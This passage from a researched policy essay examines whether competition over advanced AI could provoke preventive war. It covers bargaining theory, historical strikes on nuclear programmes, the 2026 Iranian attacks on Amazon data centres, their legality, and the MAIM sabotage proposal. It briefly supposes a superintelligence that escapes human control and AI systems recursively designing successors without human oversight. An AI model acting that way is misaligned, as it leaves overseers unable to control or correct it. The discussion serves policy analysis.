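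Governments also bargain over things that are sources of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Computing power is also a source of power, since a country that gains chips in one settlement is stronger in the next negotiation. In Powell's analysis, this need not lead to war if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but war becomes a danger when a single concession shifts it a lot. Rivals can trade chips a few thousand at a time, but the trained weights of a model that could automate AI research would be much harder to hand over in stages.

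### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, even if the first doesn't intend to threaten anyone. Building up computing power can have this effect. A government may want a large data centre to find the flaws in its own networks before a rival does, but the same chips could search for flaws in the rival's networks. The rival can't tell which use the government intends, and the government could switch from one to the other within hours. The rival may sensibly respond by building its own data centre, which alarms the first government in turn.

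Most of this hardware belongs to private companies, but foreign governments may find it as threatening as if the state owned it. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any person. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company that builds data centres to sell advertising and chatbots could therefore contribute to a security dilemma without any decision by its own government.

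Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma and an arms race. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American effort to win the race could provoke China into joining it.

Unlike the commitment problem, the security dilemma depends on uncertainty about motives, so anything that reveals a government's peaceful intentions should help. In the commitment problem, intentions may already be clear, but a government that grows stronger will face new temptations. Fearon objects that the security dilemma by itself explains why states build weapons and distrust each other, but not why they fight when a deal would leave both better off.

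An arms race can give a state one reason to attack instead of bargaining. Powell notes that a state which has to spend heavily every year to deter a rival may compare the cost of doing so indefinitely with the cost of a single war to remove the threat. If keeping up in AI took a growing share of a country's economy, war would become more tempting.

### What rivals cannot see

In the models so far, power shifts without any government choosing it, as when one country's population grows faster than another's. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make. If a rival could see every such investment, there would be peace, because the threat of a preventive war would deter any investment large enough to provoke one.

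Secrecy changes the outcome because a government that thinks it can finish a weapons programme unseen may be tempted to try. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the programme exists. In the worked example, where c is 0.1, a government attacks if it thinks the shift in power has a 60% chance of happening. If that estimate is accurate, 40% of such attacks hit a country whose power was not about to grow.

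Rivals can see only part of a country's AI development. Satellite images can reveal a data centre's size, but not whether its chips are serving advertisements, answering customers' questions or running an automated research team. A better training method could also move a country ahead without any new buildings. A rival may therefore see enough to become alarmed without being able to rule out the threat. Openness about how companies use their chips could reduce the danger, but by Debs and Monteiro's argument, it works partly because rivals could still attack.

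Poor information can also encourage caution. Standard models assume that states know when power will shift and by how much. The paper *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that states must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but less often than the standard models predict.

The difference between these two results matters for AI because two kinds of doubt are present today. A government that suspects a secret project may feel it must act before it is too late, while one that doubts whether AI will change the balance of power at all has a reason to wait.

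### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables that RAND considers most important:

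- the nature of the expected shift in power
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including the prospect of excessive demands once it is stronger

The first three correspond closely to the worked example, where the answer depends on the size and likelihood of the shift, the chance that a war would be decisive, and the value of c. The last is about how the rival would use its strength, and the example assumes that the rival would take all it could.

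The cost of war is the strongest reason to expect peace between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a raid on data centres would cost the attacker 0.1 units and a nuclear war would cost it 10. Even a 3% chance that the raid led to nuclear war would add 0.3, bringing the expected cost, c, to 0.4, the point at which the declining side never attacks.

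That result depends on what leaders think they would lose by waiting. If they believed that falling behind in AI would be as bad as a nuclear war, they would lose only about 1 unit from the nuclear war instead of 10. The same 3% chance of nuclear war would then raise c only to 0.13 and the threshold for attacking only to 53%. A 30% chance would still rule out an attack. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for running some risk of nuclear war. RAND researchers take a similar view of the extreme case. In a passage that Clark quotes, they write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and thought they could avoid a general war.

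An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks would carry less risk of escalation, but Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether such attacks would succeed. RAND suggests spreading computing power over many protected data centres, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites and an attack is even more likely to fail. At present, computing power is concentrated in a handful of enormous campuses, which are tempting targets, though destroying them would not erase copies of the models stored elsewhere.

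A state considering an attack would also have trouble deciding when to launch it. The RAND essay argues that there is no obvious threshold for a strike, and that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war. A country's first nuclear test is a single event that other governments can detect, whereas AI improves through frequent releases, none of which clearly marks the start of a permanent shift in power. A cautious leader can therefore find a reason to wait at every stage.

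Disbelief also restrains states. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. This disbelief probably explains some of today's calm, but it could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. That would persuade the sceptics, supply the missing threshold, and shorten the time available for a deal.

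Patell and Guest identify three things that a rival may doubt: that AI can give any country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at 51%, barely above the lowest threshold in the table. But a commitment problem does not require the third step. If the government feared only harsher demands from a stronger America, the first two would be enough, and on the same estimates the chance of both is 64%.

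War could also begin over Taiwan and its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. This route to war seems more plausible than a sudden raid on the American or Chinese mainland, because the United States and China already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, and AI would only have to raise the stakes.

The country that is ahead may be the most likely attacker. Burdette and Demelash found that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The bargaining model offers a possible explanation. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, so doubts about its power would no longer discourage an attack. The country might also expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier and more effective. Its rival would be the rising side, because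 it was about to acquire the same technology.

Among the countries that are behind, the weakest competitor may have the most reason to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that Russia may have more to gain than China from sabotaging a rival's AI, because China can hope to catch up, while Russia has no other way to compete.

Researchers disagree about the overall risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low extreme and Dan Hendrycks's at the high extreme. Hendrycks expects rivals to sabotage each other's projects. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. The theory alone can't establish how large the risk is, because small changes to the worked example can change the result from an attack at 17% confidence to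 no attack at all.

The low estimate is easier to defend for now. It depends heavily on nuclear weapons and the difficulty of destroying a dispersed programme, both of which should last for some time. But it also depends on leaders' doubts about AI, which may fade. RAND found the odds of attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country. Clark concludes that an adviser who persuades leaders of all this may help them prepare for AGI but may also give them a reason to attack.

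## Have states attacked rivals for such reasons before?

No government is known to have attacked another to stop it from getting ahead in AI. The closest precedents are Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, which followed an American oil embargo, and several strikes on other countries' nuclear programmes. In 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres, which a preventive attack on AI would also have to hit, though it gave a different reason.

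### Japan's shrinking window in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it bought roughly four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 Washington restricted sales of aviation fuel and the best scrap iron, and in September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, it stopped selling Japan scrap iron altogether. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Historians still argue about whether he meant to end oil sales completely. But the officials who ran the freeze released no money for oil, Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed their own restrictions, and by August Japan could buy almost no oil.

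The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline. Nagano Osami, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the country's oil stocks would last about two years, or 18 months if Japan went to war. The growth of the US Navy, which Congress had voted in 1940 to expand enormously, gave them a second deadline. Japanese planners expected their fleet's strength to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

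In November 1941, Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. The United States asked it to leave China and all of Indochina. If Japan had agreed, it would still have depended on the United States for oil, and the United States could have stopped selling again and would soon have had a far larger navy. Japan's leaders therefore faced a commitment problem as well as an oil shortage.

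On 7 December, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, and within hours Japan also attacked Malaya, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Its leaders wanted the oil and other raw materials of Southeast Asia, and to cripple the one fleet that could stop Japan from taking them. They hoped the Americans would tire of a long war and accept Japan's new empire. They did not expect to conquer the United States, and Nagano would not promise the emperor a victory.

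Japan captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within a few months. American submarines then sank so many of its tankers that by 1945 hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan. Japan lost its whole empire that year. The attack left it worse off than its planners had feared it would be if it stayed at peace.

### Does the expected loss of trade cause wars?

The political scientist Dale Copeland uses this case as a main piece of evidence for his theory of trade expectations, set out in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Liberals have long argued that trade makes war less likely because both sides would lose by fighting, while realists reply that dependence on foreign goods makes a state insecure. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on whether a state expects its trade to continue.

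His idea can be put as a simple sum. Let B be what a country gains from trade, C what it would suffer if its partner cut it off after it had come to rely on the imports, and p the chance that trade will continue. The expected value of trading is then

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

If B is 10 and C is 20, a country that is 90% sure trade will continue values that trade at 7. If its confidence drops to 50%, the value falls to −5, even though current trade may be unchanged. The value is zero when the country sees a two-thirds chance of continued trade. Below that, war looks better by comparison, especially a war to seize the source of the goods. A country that had never come to rely on the imports would have a small C and much less to fear from losing them.

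The theory explains why Japan, which depended heavily on American oil, fought the United States instead of keeping the peace for the sake of trade. There are three serious objections to it, at least as an explanation of 1941.

The United States stopped selling oil to Japan because Japan was conquering its neighbours. Japan could have improved its trade prospects by leaving China, so the embargo was partly a result of the aggression it is supposed to explain. Copeland partly answers this objection by tracing Japan's turn to conquest to the tariffs and closed colonial markets of the early 1930s.

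Another explanation is domestic politics. Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that Japan's army and navy each had its own programme of expansion, and that no one in the government was strong enough to make either compromise. The army would not withdraw from China after four years of losses there. On this account, a deal that would have benefited Japan failed because the people who had to approve it stood to lose from it.

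Embargoes are also much more common than the wars attributed to them. In 1973, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and the Americans did not seize their oilfields, although British officials thought they might. An embargo alone does not seem to be enough to cause a war. In 1941, Japan also had a navy that would never again be so strong relative to America's.

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would put it under less time pressure than cutting off oil did, because its existing chips would keep working. The country would fall behind gradually, without a deadline like the date when a fleet runs out of fuel.

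### Who attacks nuclear programmes?

A nuclear programme resembles an AI programme in that it promises a sudden gain in power, and outsiders can't be sure how far it has got. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They found that three things made this more likely:

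- the two countries had fought each other before
- the country with the programme was highly autocratic
- the two had divergent interests in foreign policy

The result for past fighting is statistically strong, with an estimated effect of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues (2020) obtained the same numbers when they reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code. Their rerun confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show that the pattern will hold for new cases or other technologies.

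In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. States accepted substantial consequences when they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them, which fits the bargaining model.

A later survey, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941. Most took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. In the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material they believed Germany needed for a bomb. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. By 2012, Israel had carried out the only two peacetime strikes, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

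Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, applied their results to Iran. Iran was an autocracy, which made talk of an attack likely. But it had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, so they judged an actual attack less likely than the press implied. Israel and the United States held off for another 13 years. In 2024, Iran and Israel fired missiles directly at each other's territory for the first time, and in June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities. This sequence is consistent with the statistical pattern they found, though one case can't confirm it.

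### The strikes that governments called off

Israel's raids are famous, while the attacks that leaders planned and then dropped are mostly known from archives and memoirs. Fuhrmann's survey describes several.

| Possible attacker and target | What it considered | Why it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, early 1960s | Air strikes, even with tactical nuclear weapons, or sabotage by Taiwanese agents | Officials thought the military costs too high | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
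| Soviet Union and South Africa, 1970s | A strike on an important nuclear plant | Washington did not agree to help | South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | A raid on the Kahuta enrichment plant, with Israel | Fear of condemnation was one reason | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Strikes on nuclear sites | The likely cost of war, and then a deal | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

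The Chinese case is the most useful for thinking about AI, because it involved two large powers and a technology that one thought the other must not have. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in 1963 his government sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together against China's programme. The Soviets showed no interest. The next year, Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested its bomb a month later. In 1972, President Nixon visited Beijing. American leaders had correctly predicted that China would build a bomb, but they greatly overestimated how much it would harm the United States.

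Fear of a rival's bomb was present in every attack, but it does not always lead to one. The United States had the same fear in 1963 and did not attack. India had it in 1984, when Indira Gandhi approved a raid and called it off at the last minute. Looking only at the attacks would therefore make fear seem more likely to lead to war than it is.

The record also gives a rough idea of how often serious planning ends in an attack. Fuhrmann's survey includes twelve cases where the target had no nuclear weapons, counting each pair of opponents once and treating allies as one side. Six of them ended in an attack, four during a war that was already under way. Of the eight cases where a state considered an attack in peacetime, two ended in a strike, or three of nine if the 2025 attack on Iran is included. The true share is probably lower, because governments have no reason to publicise the plans they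 abandon, and some of those plans must still be secret. Most rivals never planned an attack at all. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two countries had no history of major war.

States have been even more reluctant to attack rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered one on China in 1969, and Libya wanted to hit Israel's Dimona plant after 1981, but none of them went ahead. The exception was Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. The pattern suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other over AI, but it is based on few cases.

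### Did the attacks work?

In 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. The raid achieved its immediate aim of destroying the reactor, and it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and used them to destroy Israel. He wanted to prevent a future attack, and nobody claimed that one was about to happen.

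The longer-term results were much less clear. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly run, yet ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a weapon.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraq wanted to learn skills at Osirak that it could use later in a different reactor. It had not intended to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself, which was under international inspection. After the raid, Iraq's effort became more focused and determined, and the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

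No one can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway, perhaps by an easier route and with the help that France withdrew after the raid. There is good evidence that the attack made Iraq try harder to build a bomb, but it is more doubtful that it brought Iraq closer to having one.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding would cost too much, or fail to find another foreign supplier. One that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has influential people who want to continue, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria was at an early stage. Israel destroyed its only reactor in 2007, before it began operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. The Allied raids on the Norwegian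 plant had to continue for years. A bombing in November 1943 set back production by only a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

China and the United States would both be among the most advanced countries in AI. Each has thousands of engineers who know how to train a frontier model, and neither relies on one building. An attack would destroy chips, which are hard to replace, but it would leave the knowledge intact and convince the victim that it needed to win.

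### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel's government said that Iran could soon have a bomb. America's director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building one, so by that assessment the strikes were preventive. Over the previous year, Israel had made an attack less risky by damaging Iran's air defences and weakening Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

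The strikes severely damaged the enrichment sites but left outsiders knowing less about the programme. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, still relies on an estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium on the day the war began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not establish the uranium's current amount, form or location.

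Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to Iran's main sites since the attack, and that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. The IAEA's board demanded access in June 2026 but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). Iran replied that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026).

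It is too early to tell whether the attacks delayed an Iranian bomb or made one more likely. They have already made the next decision harder for Iran's enemies, who must now guess at things that inspectors used to measure. Debs and Monteiro argue that such ignorance is a cause of preventive war. Iran's defenders can also point out that it was open to some inspection when Israel bombed it, which weakens the case for openness for any country that may have to decide whether to let foreigners inspect its data centres.

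### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The second war with Iran also brought the first deliberate attacks by a state on commercial data centres in wartime. The United States and Israel began their campaign on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at their forces and at Gulf states that host American bases. Before dawn on 1 March, its Shahed drones hit buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. The table separates what others have confirmed from what only Iran has claimed.

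| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Amazon confirmed direct hits |
| Start of March | A drone landing nearby damaged an AWS data centre in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage; Iranian media called it deliberate |
| 11 March | A missile hit a data centre of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran | Press report; apparently an American or Israeli strike |
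| 1 April | Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire |
| 2 April | Iran attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Claim by Iranian state media |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain | Iranian claim without independent evidence |
| 24 July | Iran targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain | Iranian claim |

Amazon, quoted in Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026), reported structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

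AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A second Bahraini zone went down in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved, using backups or copies they could still reach.

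Amazon had designed for fires and power cuts, which seldom affect several sites at once, but an enemy can choose to hit them all. A frontier model would survive if its developer kept copies elsewhere, but the developer could still wait many months for new buildings and chips. Six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

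Data centres are also easy to hit. They are enormous, and their guards and fences are there to keep out intruders. In Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Sam Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can shut one down by destroying some of its chillers, the cooling machines that often stand outside the building. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, suggests that companies building in the Gulf may need missile defences.

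### What did Iran want?

Iran's Fars News Agency, which Kahn quotes, said Iran had hit the Bahrain site to find out how such data centres were helping its enemy's armed forces and spies. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, and several news organisations reported that it ran Anthropic's Claude models there for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran. No public evidence shows that the military used the buildings Iran hit.

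On 31 March, Iran declared 18 American technology companies to be legitimate targets. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) names 12 of them, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. The list also includes Boeing and Tesla, which suggests that Iran was not choosing targets to slow down American AI research. In April, Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). That threat came days after the one against the companies, during the same war. Iran said the attack it claimed on 21 July was retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station.

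Others doubt even the military motive. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as an effort to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defence missiles and raising the economic cost of the war. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech thinks Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States, or may simply have hit what it could. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries. Defenders stopped the vast majority, and some of the rest hit airports and hotels.

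Iran was already under attack, and nothing in its statements suggests that it was trying to stop the United States from gaining a lead in AI, which is the motive that would matter in a race for AGI. The episode is good evidence that data centres are vulnerable to attack and that a government at war will treat American companies' computing power as part of American power, but it is weak evidence that anyone would start a war over who has more computing power.

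### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the law of armed conflict, a military may attack only military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the accepted two-part test for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

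Whether a data centre passes the first part of the test depends on its current use and its intended future use. A centre that stores battlefield intelligence or runs software for choosing targets would pass, but one that holds the personnel files of park rangers would not, even if the rangers work for an army department. A military contract with the owner, such as Amazon has, isn't enough, because the building itself must be serving the war or be almost certain to do so.

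An attacker has to establish this before it fires. Under the prevailing view, it must treat the building as civilian if there is real doubt. Iran's stated aim of finding out what the data centres were for is therefore no defence. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep defence data in the United States or on American bases, which makes military use of the Gulf sites less likely. But armed forces like to run AI close to the fighting to avoid delays, and other countries' forces might have used the buildings. If no military was using them or about to use them, the attacks were unlawful.

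Legal opinion leans against Iran, with varying confidence. According to Just Security, there is too little public information for a final verdict. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the attacks likely war crimes. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues more broadly that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, and that governments and companies must take care not to make them targets.

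The hardest cases are buildings with both kinds of user. Suppose a data centre has 100 rows of servers, of which five run an enemy's targeting software and 95 serve banks and hospitals. The five rows are enough to make the entire building a military objective. The attacker must then ask whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there are two views of what to count:

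- The United States and Israel do not count damage to the other 95 rows, since they are part of the same objective. They would still count people inside and damage to neighbouring buildings.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross does count the civilian rows. It would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on the five.

Both views count foreseeable deaths and injuries further away, for instance if the hospitals could no longer treat patients, but not mere inconvenience, such as a day without a banking app. If the targeting software can move to a backup data centre within minutes, destroying this one gains the attacker little and so justifies less civilian harm.

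Governments that use commercial data centres also have a duty to do what is feasible to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for example by putting military work in separate buildings. South Korea keeps sensitive defence files in a dedicated centre. Israel argues that the large cloud companies offer computing power it could not get from state-owned facilities alone, and other armed forces are likely to be in the same position as AI grows more demanding. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that relying on commercial clouds could widen wars, because one side's military computing may take place in a neutral country.

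These rules apply once a war has begun. In peacetime, the UN Charter bars a government from bombing a rival's data centre except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Most international lawyers do not accept self-defence against a threat that is still years away. Even during a war, the attack would have to offer a concrete military advantage. A half-built data centre could qualify as a target if the enemy clearly intended it for military use, but the possibility that it would one day produce a superintelligence would be too speculative.

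## Would threats of sabotage prevent a race or start a war?

If governments can wreck each other's AI projects, the threat of sabotage might keep any of them from racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under MAIM, any state that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

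The paper was partly a reply to a commission advising the US Congress, which had suggested a crash programme to build advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would see the project's facility by satellite and would not wait to learn how the project turned out. China would have a reason to stop it either way, because a superintelligence under American control would leave China at America's mercy, and one that escaped control would endanger everyone.

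### What the proposal involves

The sabotage could start quietly and get more severe if the other side carried on. The paper describes a sequence that begins with spying on developers and escalates to covert interference in their work, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical attacks on the same targets. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

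They also argue that the conditions for this standoff already exist. States can spy on AI companies fairly easily, and no defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site before it opened. In their view, governments don't need a treaty as long as they recognise that all of them are exposed.

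To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke sabotage, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also recommend that governments agree not to fortify their data centres. This proposal is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

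### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival sees as a threat to its survival |
| The response | Devastating retaliation | Sabotage of the project |
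| What has to be vulnerable | Cities and industry | Data centres, chips and software |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's conduct |

MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not encouraging, because inspectors lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites after the 2025 strikes.

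Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and judge that four are missing for AI and three are uncertain. A country under nuclear attack, for example, knows who launched the missiles and can count on some of its own weapons surviving. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither condition. They argue that it doesn't depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a government from racing even if nobody could trace the saboteur.

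Hidden sabotage works better for stopping a project than for warning a rival. Training a large model is unpredictable, so a developer may mistake sabotage for a software fault and try again. If a government wants its rival to understand that it has gone too far, it has to let the rival know what happened and then face the consequences.

### Where is the red line?

A threat can change a rival's behaviour only if the rival knows what would trigger it and the government making the threat can tell when that has happened. Hendrycks proposes making the trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development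 would fit into a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks this line comes too late and is too vague. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Suppose AI does part of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating 90% of the work then makes research ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it 100 times faster. A country could get the tenfold speedup without ever running fully autonomous research, and a foreign intelligence agency would struggle to tell 90% automation from 99%.

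Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, but no rival seems willing to test the limit. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, a mild act of sabotage would show the other side that it had crossed the line.

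The comparison is imperfect because an attack that blacks out a country is a rare event that everyone would recognise and a government can easily avoid causing, whereas AI companies train new models all the time. A vague threat against some of that work gives them little idea of what to avoid.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They accept that the line may have to come earlier if Abecassis is right, and think inspections would make this possible.

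MIRI argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors they may not know when to carry out the threat. To get around this, Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary spying, which they consider easy because security at most AI laboratories is lax. That may be true now, but a company that took the threat of sabotage seriously would presumably improve its security.

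### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a developer but do little else. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company can rebuild a ruined data centre or move the work elsewhere.

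The wider history of cyberattacks supports these doubts. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, partly because attackers have found it hard to predict the results and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could make up for the shortage of experts, but it is less clear that they could predict how long an attack would disable a rival's programme.

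In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed AI development on both sides, but no spying, hacking or bombing stopped it. The exercises are weak evidence because there were few of them and their designers had to guess how well sabotage would work.

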